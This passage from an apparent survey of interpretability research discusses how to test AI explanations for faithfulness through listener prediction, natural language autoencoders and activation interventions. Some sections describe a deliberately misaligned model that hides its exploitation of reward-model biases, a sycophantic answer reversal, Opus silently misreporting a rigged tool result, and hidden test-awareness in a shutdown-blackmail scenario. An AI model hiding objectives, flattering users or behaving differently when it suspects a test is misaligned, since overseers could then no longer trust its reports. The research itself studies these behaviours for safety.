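An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets a listener predict how the model will answer changed inputs. Pres and colleagues give an example in which a model's explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is true, an auditor knows exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

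A listener can often guess the model's answer anyway, so accuracy with the explanation isn't informative on its own. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the listener $P$ make two predictions:

$$\hat{y}'_{1} = P(x, y, x') \qquad\qquad \hat{y}'_{2} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the model's answer to it, $x'$ is the changed input and $e$ is the explanation. The two predictions differ only in whether the listener has the explanation, so any consistent improvement must come from it. A language model can make both predictions in separate conversations. People remember their first attempt, so it is safer to give the explanation to only one of two groups. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models, and notes that a gain near zero may only mean that the listeners were already accurate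 without the explanation.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, as Denamganaï did for NLAs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls the result the normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

The choice of changed inputs matters as much as the formula. In an example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking the listener whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests whether the listener knows what the model believes about dollar bills. Listeners can also ignore the explanation and rely on their own knowledge of the world, which *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) considers a basic difficulty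 with such tests. Comparing listeners who have the explanation with listeners who have the same knowledge but no explanation removes much of this problem.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the two-prediction design, both listeners are given the original answer and make a prediction about a different input. This prevents answer leakage, where an explanation scores well just by stating the answer. In a simpler test where the listener predicts the original answer, "The review is positive because the writer loved the film" would get a perfect score.

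The explainer should write the explanation before it sees the changed inputs. Otherwise, it can include the model's answers to them in the explanation, and the leak can return. The checker also needs a good mix of inputs that change the model's answer and inputs that don't. If the model keeps its original answer for nearly every changed input, a listener can do well by repeating that answer.

Some experiments give the listener the original problem to solve, with the explanation as help. The checker then has to delete the answer from the explanation so that the listener can't copy it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used another model to do this. Deleting the answer is only a partial fix, because an explanation that stops at "12 × 4 + 3" leaves the listener only arithmetic to do. A stricter checker could also show a listener the explanation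 without the problem, and exclude every case in which the listener still gets the answer.

### How much explanations help

Older tests check explanations without involving a second agent. In a self-consistency check, researchers ask a model which change to the input would flip its answer, make that change, and run the model again. In a cue test, they add a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and check whether a model that changes its answer cites the remark as the reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say the cue test no longer works on frontier models because they have learned to ignore such remarks. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

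Mayne and colleagues instead used records from seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They collected 7,000 pairs of records, tested 18 models, and used five other models as listeners. The explanations raised the listeners' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed between 11% and 36.5% of the gap.

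The gap can't close completely, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. A listener who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would close 77.8% of it, while Qwen's explanations closed 35.6%. The gain also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across all the models for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Explanations misled every listener in about 6% to 9% of cases for most of the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The model spared the women both times, which listeners could not have predicted from its explanation.

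These gains are limited evidence of faithfulness, because explanations from other model families helped almost as much. The models' own explanations closed 30.2% to 35.9% of the gap, and explanations from an outside model that had given the same answer closed 28.0% to 33.2%. So an explainer with no access to the target model's internals could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit, apparently because a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer was enough most of the time. The remaining tenth is consistent with privileged access but doesn't prove it.

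### Training explanations to help a listener

If a listener's accuracy can score an explanation, it can also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models this way on their chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For cues, the method works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and have the target model answer with and without it.
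2. Have a listener read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predict the answer to the version without it. A second listener predicts from the answer alone.
3. If the first listener is wrong, have the target model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence accurately, with up to ten attempts.
4. Train the target model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

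The reward penalises the model for hiding that it followed the cue, but not for following it. In one example, a user asked gpt-oss-120b whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and said they thought it wasn't. After training, the model argued that it was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered that it wasn't.

Training raised the listener's score on cues by about 35 points. The score combines how often the listener detects that a cue changed the answer with how often it correctly says that a cue did not. On one dataset of logic questions, detection rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not just learned to say that a cue changed its answer whenever one was present. When the listener saw only the answer, its predictions hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Before training,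 these cues still changed about a third of gpt-oss-120b's answers, so cue tests remain useful for some open models.

The gain was only about 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different mineral or replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets, that gain came mainly from the model's answers becoming easier to predict. The training also helped little on cues that argue against an answer, like a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for those cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an answer. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between cues and general changes. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, much as Cheah's models did with inserted words.

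### Passing reasoning to another model

Pal and colleagues tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They gave five open reasoning models 100 medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes, and replaced each model's reasoning with another model's. Two models agreed 25% of the time without any reasoning and up to 66% of the time with shared reasoning. On tasks that required inferring an instruction from examples, the increase was smaller, from 54% to 62%.

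Agreement and accuracy are different things, as the share of correct medical answers shows:

| Model that answers | No reasoning | Reasoning from Nemotron 1.5B | Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 24% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 34% | 44% |

Reasoning from the weakest model nearly halved GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy. Models often converged on the same wrong answer, even though the researchers had removed stated answers from the reasoning. After a small DeepSeek model was trained with reinforcement learning, agreement among other models using its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

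Reasoning that transfers well has influenced the listener, but the listener may not have learned how the target works. Suppose the target converts a patient's weight from pounds to kilograms incorrectly. Any listener who follows its steps will get the same wrong result for that patient. A listener who has noticed the faulty conversion will also predict the target's error for the next patient, without seeing any new reasoning. Only the prediction for the next patient tests knowledge of the target, and Pal and colleagues did not ask for it. They did ask 15 researchers to rate how clear some of the reasoning was, and the kinds that produced more agreement between models also got higher ratings, but the researchers never had to use the reasoning.

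Explanations can also serve as teaching examples. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), the listener is a model that sees a few solved examples in its prompt, each with an explanation, and then has to solve a new problem. The paper compares explanations from people, the model itself and another model, using four models and six benchmarks.

Adding explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks. Explanations from another model were often the most useful and compared well with those written by people. The usefulness of the model's own explanations depended more on which examples the researchers picked. Results on mathematics were mixed.

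Choosing the model's most faithful explanations helped only slightly on average and sometimes made things worse. The two measures of faithfulness also often selected different explanations. The examples were all problems the model had originally got wrong, and the researchers had it write a new explanation for each correct answer. On average, these were more useful than the explanations for its original answers, although they justified answers the model had not reached. Some of the benefit remained even when the researchers attached explanations to the wrong examples. Evidently, an explanation can be useful here because it is about the subject, or perhaps just because it shows what an explanation looks like.

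### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing a model is harder than predicting its next answer because the auditor isn't told which behaviour needs explaining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with auditing, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the original auditing game, in which four teams of researchers investigated such a model and three found its objective. Their methods included SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the model's training data.

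The model's objective is to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score its answers during training. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as scoring answers lower when they tell users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

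The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. It had to identify the root cause of the misalignment and list as many of the resulting odd behaviours as it could. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the model had knowledge of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and not just that the model had a preference for chocolate.

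Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

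SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects the quirks. The SAE and the NLA were trained on general text that did not include the invented documents. In an earlier study, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents, so an SAE may mostly help by retrieving text it was trained on.

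Searching the pretraining data alone also worked well, and adding an NLA did not help. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining data, apparently because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and looked there. Giving these agents an NLA raised their success rate. So NLAs are most useful when the documents that reveal the cause are missing or when the agent searches in the wrong place.

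NLAs helped agents link odd behaviours to their causes, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. About six out of seven audits with an NLA and no training data still failed, and Anthropic itself calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment.

Two set-up choices may have favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found signs of reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it meant that an agent could win largely by quoting the NLA. The researchers knew the quoted claim was true because they had planted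 the objective, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know whether such a claim was true.

### What the verbalizer already knew

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it began with what that model had learned from the Oxford documents, even though its own training text did not include them. An auditor of a real model would probably also start from a copy, but then a phrase like "known reward model biases" has two possible sources. The activation may have encoded the idea, or it may have encoded only chocolate in a recipe and the verbalizer may have added what it had learned about chocolate from the documents, just as a verbalizer can turn "Tokyo" into "Japan".

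Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training the NLA drew out knowledge the misaligned model already had, which is compatible with either account. The failure at the later layer is some evidence that the activation matters, because a verbalizer working from memory could have named reward models there too. This assumes that those verbalizers also started from the misaligned model. A more direct control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had written a chocolate recipe. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, that information would be coming from its own memory.

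The auditor can win the game even if the verbalizer supplied the idea itself, because that knowledge still came from the suspect model, and the auditor only had to show that the model had it. But in that case the auditor can't conclude that the model was using the idea when it added the chocolate. Starting from the suspect model also isn't always an advantage. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a model with a secret could become worse at reporting the secret.

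The result also may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. In the CHIVE tests by Karvonen and colleagues, which used ordinary prompts, NLAs and similar tools did not help the listener, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they produce content that is not in the prompt, such as mentions of reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, and the listener needs to know how it is connected to the mistake. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

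Karvonen and colleagues also added a comparison that the case studies in the NLA paper lacked. In one case study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, and researchers used NLA explanations to find faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the correct cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time in all four cases. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped. Someone would also still have to find out which of the three guesses was right. But the result suggests that a capable listener often needs an explanation more to choose between possible causes than to think of them.

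### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

All of these listeners had roughly as much knowledge as the target model. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can acquire knowledge that only a machine has. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person.

They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations, much like features in a language model. To find the direction $v_{c,l}$ for a concept $c$ at layer $l$, they solved

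$$\min \lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept's constraints hold}$$

Minimising this norm favours directions that involve few of the layer's numbers. The constraints came partly from AlphaZero's search through possible moves, so a concept could describe a plan spanning several moves. The researchers then kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The concepts also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept could learn it and use it on a task.

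Four leading grandmasters received the concepts as chess positions, with no description in words. They tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where they are attacking, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

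This result is encouraging, but the study is very small. It compares the grandmasters with their own earlier scores, so practice with unusual positions may explain part of the improvement. A comparison group that studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concepts would help rule this out. The score also counts only the move, and a grandmaster can choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, which is better evidence of learning than the moves alone. However, people can find a convincing reason for almost any strong move after seeing it.

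### Models as teachers

The chess positions were the same for every grandmaster. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should instead adapt its explanations to the person it is talking to. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands during a conversation, and uses this to help them understand the model. For instance, a chess model might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, invent a word for a new concept, and set puzzles that lead up to it. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no experiment.

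The most serious objection is that a deceptive model would be a dangerous teacher, because knowing what a person believes makes it easier to mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, since a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what researchers can observe. This might catch some lies, but the experiments with injected concepts show that a model's reports under such conditions can be unreliable even without any intent to deceive.

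Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas a list of features or a circuit diagram can be shared and criticised. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end. That would help, but the report would be another explanation to test.

Evaluation may be the hardest part because the person's replies shape the explanation. No two people receive the same one, so it is difficult to repeat an experiment or identify what caused the result. Language models can stand in for people in early tests, but they may understand explanations that people would not, as machine-only synonyms like "lack" in Hewitt's work suggest. Kim and colleagues say the final test should be whether people get better at a real task, such as debugging a model. That would measure how useful the explanation is. A simulation test at the end of the conversation could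 check whether the person had also learned something true about the model.

### Why usefulness is evidence but not proof

A faithful explanation should usually help a listener, so an explanation that helps is more likely to be faithful than one that doesn't. How much more likely depends on how often unfaithful explanations help too. If $F$ means that an explanation is faithful and $H$ that it helped, then

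$$\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(\text{not }F\mid H)} = \frac{P(H\mid F)}{P(H\mid \text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}$$

Suppose that faithful and unfaithful explanations are equally common, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 75% of the unfaithful ones help another agent. If an explanation helps, the chance that it is faithful rises only from 50% to 55%. The experiments above suggest that the share of unfaithful explanations that help is often high. Explanations from unrelated models provided most of the benefit in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, and some explanations in Dhaini and colleagues' study helped even when attached to the wrong example. Successful reconstruction is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because NLAs can rebuild activations from mostly false text.

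A checker can lower that percentage by choosing inputs on which a plausible but false explanation would lead to a wrong prediction. If only 15% of unfaithful explanations help on such inputs, the same success raises the chance to 86%. For the patient with heart disease, blood pressure is an obvious alternative explanation to age. The two tend to rise together, so on most real records a listener who believes that age was decisive will predict well even if the model used only blood pressure. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a young patient with high blood pressure.

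A failed test isn't conclusive either. The listener may have misunderstood a faithful explanation, or may have predicted so well without it that the explanation could add little.

An explanation can let a listener predict a model's answers perfectly without fully showing how the model computes them. One model might compare the patient's age with a threshold, while another matches the patient to similar patients in its training data and gives the same diagnosis. If the two models always give the same answers, "age was decisive" helps a listener predict both equally well, and the listener can't tell from the answers which model it describes.

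## Testing the explanation by intervention

An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. Changing the model's activations is a better test of the computation, because altering one step shows what depends on it.

A model may encode information without using it, so finding that information in the activations isn't enough either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test for this by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If performance doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on that direction, although it may have used another copy of the information that the probe missed.

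There are three ways to test a written explanation by intervention or against independent evidence:

- Edit the explanation, convert the edit into a change in the activations, and watch the model's behaviour.
- Change the supposed cause and see whether the explanation changes with it.
- Trace the computation with a method that doesn't involve the explainer.

A trained explainer can predict the results of some patching experiments, but someone still has to run a sample of them to know whether the predictions are right.

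### Neurons that fit a description without carrying the concept

Huang and colleagues designed an early causal test for the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote of GPT-2 XL neurons. Their example is a neuron described as "years". A model reads "The year after 2023 is" and continues with 2024. The researchers rerun the prompt, but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. In general, the test requires that

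$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the prompt the model is processing, $s$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement, and $z$ is the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$. The function $\tau$ picks out the relevant part of the model's behaviour, in this case the year it outputs. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the equation holds.

Huang and colleagues grouped similar descriptions into a few concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and chose tasks that depend on them, such as naming a country's capital. They then patched increasing shares of the neurons, selected by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words, or at random.

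On most tasks, editing neurons selected by their descriptions had about as much effect as editing random ones. For numbers, selecting neurons by description did better than chance, but selecting them by their activations worked far better still.

The test provides less evidence about any single description. Patching all the neurons changed the output, and in the first layer the 20% that best tracked a concept, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which patching one neuron was enough. A neuron that carries a small share of a concept would therefore fail the test on its own, even if its description were correct. Descriptions can also be too vague to test properly. "Numerical values" would fit both a neuron that detects numbers and one that helps compare them, and only a comparison task would show the second neuron's role.

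### Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse"

The reconstructor in an NLA turns any text into an activation, so researchers can intervene through the explanation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming task. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it might follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme, as earlier work had found in Claude Haiku 3.5.

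To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor converted the original text $z_{\text{orig}}$ and the edited text $z_{\text{edit}}$ into activations, and the researchers steered with the difference:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}}) \qquad\qquad h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

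The second formula adds a vector that points in the direction of the edit and is $\alpha$ times as long as the original activation $h$. The researchers added this vector only at the line break and only at the layer they had trained the NLA on.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a success rate of about half. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit seems to have overridden the rhyme instead of giving Opus a coherent new plan.

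Replacing the activation directly would be a more precise test. The researchers swapped the original activation at the line break for the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, rescaled to the same length. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. For Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning, and the swap consistently produced "mouse".

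Steering may have succeeded where replacement failed because it keeps the original activation. Replacement discards everything the explanation left out, which is a lot for the Opus NLA, with its FVE of only about 0.6. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also cancels any errors they share. But steering gives weaker evidence about what the model normally uses. A strong enough push towards "mouse" could displace "rabbit" whether or not Opus had planned to write "rabbit".

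Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted the rhyme experiment to show that the text of an explanation is causally connected to what the model writes, not to compete with other steering methods. *VERS* (2026) has since used edited explanations to steer reasoning models.

### Replacing "reward" with "penalty"

The rhyme result has a simpler explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse" many times, so the steering vector may just have made Opus more likely to write "mouse", without affecting any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't rule this out. Their next experiment used an edit that didn't contain the expected answer.

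Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewards even numbers. Without the code, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations included statements that even numbers were rewarded and that the situation might be an alignment test.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They steered only at the token that closes the reward code, where the explanations mentioned the reward most clearly, using the average of the steering vectors from five explanations. This made Opus give odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector did. Every answer was still a number. They ran the experiment ten times with new explanations, and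 the result was repeatable within this set-up.

This largely answers the objection about vocabulary. If the vector only made Opus more likely to write "penalty", there would be no obvious reason for Opus to produce 37 instead of 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the situation that Opus formed before it chose the number.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker reading, that the steering vector may work like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, steering would show only that something at this token affects the choice. It could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to steering in the same way.

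This task also doesn't distinguish between reversing the information about the reward and erasing it. Either could restore odd numbers, since Opus gives them when no reward is present. A random vector controls for general disruption but not for this erasure. A better test would ask for any whole number. If the edit reverses the reward, Opus should then avoid even numbers, but if it only erases the reward, Opus should return to whatever mixture it gives without the code.

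Opus's preference for even numbers also changed with small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and with tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. The researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public API. The result still holds where the behaviour occurred, but these problems make it poor evidence of how Opus usually responds to rewards.

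### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can observe

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. This suspicion is called evaluation awareness, and a model may have it without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and gave reasons that did not mention a test. But the NLA's explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model.

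Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, excluding tool calls, and used the NLA to generate an explanation of the activation at each one. A grading model then looked for signs of test recognition in each explanation, and a single positive explanation was enough to count the transcript as "aware". Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

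They used three manipulations:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of real coding transcripts |
| Steer towards or away from evaluation awareness | The measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested |
| Rewrite evaluation prompts to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations tested |

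On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, Opus never said that it suspected a test. The 4% for real use came from two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In both, the user was designing evaluations, so the explanations reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion that the conversation was itself a test.

The researchers made the steering vectors by subtracting activations on an ordinary prompt from activations on a matched prompt that said the model was being tested. Steering changed the measure even on exam benchmarks where Opus never mentioned a test. For the realism edits, Claude rewrote formal questions as ordinary requests. For example, it turned a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Several of the differences in results between original and rewritten prompts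 were small enough to be noise.

These results are better suited to comparisons than to estimating absolute levels of awareness. If 20% of transcripts count as aware, that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test in exactly a fifth of conversations. The percentage depends heavily on the rule that one positive explanation is enough. If the grading model wrongly flagged just one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with explanations from 50 tokens each, and about 10% with explanations from 100, even if the model never suspected a test.

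The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, Opus stated a suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected one. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The 5% threshold also needs some caution. With only two positive cases in 50, the underlying rate for real coding transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% isn't clearly different from real use.

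What the measure detects is also disputed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the manipulations show that some state differs between tests and real use, but don't show that this state is a belief about being tested. It might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format, which rewriting the prompt would also weaken. Steering targets the concept more closely because the vectors came from an explicit statement about testing. But the NLA then read activations that contained the added vector, so more mentions of tests may only show that it can report an injected concept.

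Separating these possibilities would require cases where format and belief conflict. For example, real students send exam questions to chatbots, and a careful evaluator can write a test that looks like ordinary work. If the NLA reports a test only for the exam questions, it is probably detecting the format. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related control for a different kind of reader. It swaps the activation while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, to check whether the ranking changes.

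Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use an NLA instead of asking Opus whether it had been in a test, although asking would take less work. Opus might work out the answer only when asked, using clues it had not put together earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. Neither reason rules out linear probes, which the researchers say could also work.

### Tracing the computation another way

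In the same paper, another method supported the NLA's account of a computation. During an audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer while reading the problem and later relied on its stored answer instead of the tool's.

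The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own earlier answer. The graph doesn't use the explainer's text, so the explainer's tendency to generate plausible stories could not have produced this evidence.

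The graph supports only part of the explanations, since the researchers didn't use it to test the references to deception. Those references appeared only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer, so the researchers interpreted them as Opus noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone. That interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on the same NLA correctly locating the deception-related content.

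An attribution graph can also be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that some graphs describe a substitute model trained to imitate the original, and two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. The paper describes an earlier experiment that reduced this problem by intervening on the original model. Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed an intermediate "Texas" feature. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A similar intervention would strengthen the explanation in the tool case. If the stored answer determined what Opus reported, suppressing the "ends with 91" features should make it report 492.

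Independent evidence can also come from outside the model. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to some English prompts. In one of these conversations, the explanations described the user as Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply, so the word was not the cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which Opus unexpectedly replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before Opus used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The other languages serve as a control, because a verbalizer that often mentioned foreign languages at random would have mentioned them too.

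The pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated only the prompts in some of the training data, and they later found such data. Clues to a user's "real" language would help a model predict the responses in these examples. The finding strongly supports the explanation because the researchers predicted a specific kind of error in the data before they found it. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

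Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the causes in both cases from a description of the behaviour. These guesses could not show what had happened inside Opus, but the attribution graph provided some evidence of it.

### When an intervention fails

If editing an explanation doesn't change the model's behaviour, the explanation may be false. But the result could have several other causes, and a checker can test for most of them.

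| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The researchers edited the wrong layer | Repeat the edit at other layers, using explainers trained for them |
| The information is spread over several tokens | Make the edit at all of those tokens |
| The reconstruction is poor | Insert the activation rebuilt from the unedited explanation and see whether the original behaviour survives |
| The edit barely changed the rebuilt activation | Measure the length of $\Delta$ before rescaling it |
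| The explanation is false | Run the same procedure on a similar case with a known cause |

A test may well use the wrong layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six of the models that hide a secret word, the NLA named the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer it had not been trained on. It also reported a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. A concept may be easy to detect at one point in a computation and much harder to detect later.

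Information also varies in how widely it is spread across tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere. But when Qwen invented a missing fact without admitting it, signs of the invention appeared about equally often throughout the made-up passage. Editing one token might therefore be enough to affect the secret word, but probably not to remove every sign of an invention.

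The length of $\Delta$ matters because the steering formula scales $\Delta$ to full strength however short it was. If the edited words barely affect the reconstructor's output, the two rebuilt activations are almost identical, and their difference, which the formula scales up, is mostly noise. A checker who doesn't look at the original length could mistake the effect of that noise for a meaningful result, or count its lack of effect against the explanation.

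This problem may be common. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false alternatives. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control showed that the method often misses information known to be present. Even so, editing a randomly chosen detail in one of these explanations will often do nothing useful. Dingeto suggests that most of the missing details were never in the activation.

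In tests on synthetic data, Dingeto also found that some reconstructors relied on false wording as a private code, which separately trained reconstructors mostly couldn't decode. If an explanation contains such a code, editing a word may produce a large $\Delta$ that has little to do with the word's English meaning. The rhyme edit is unlikely to have this problem, because changing the text to "mouse" made Opus write about a mouse. For less obvious edits, a checker can test whether another reconstructor produces a similar direction.

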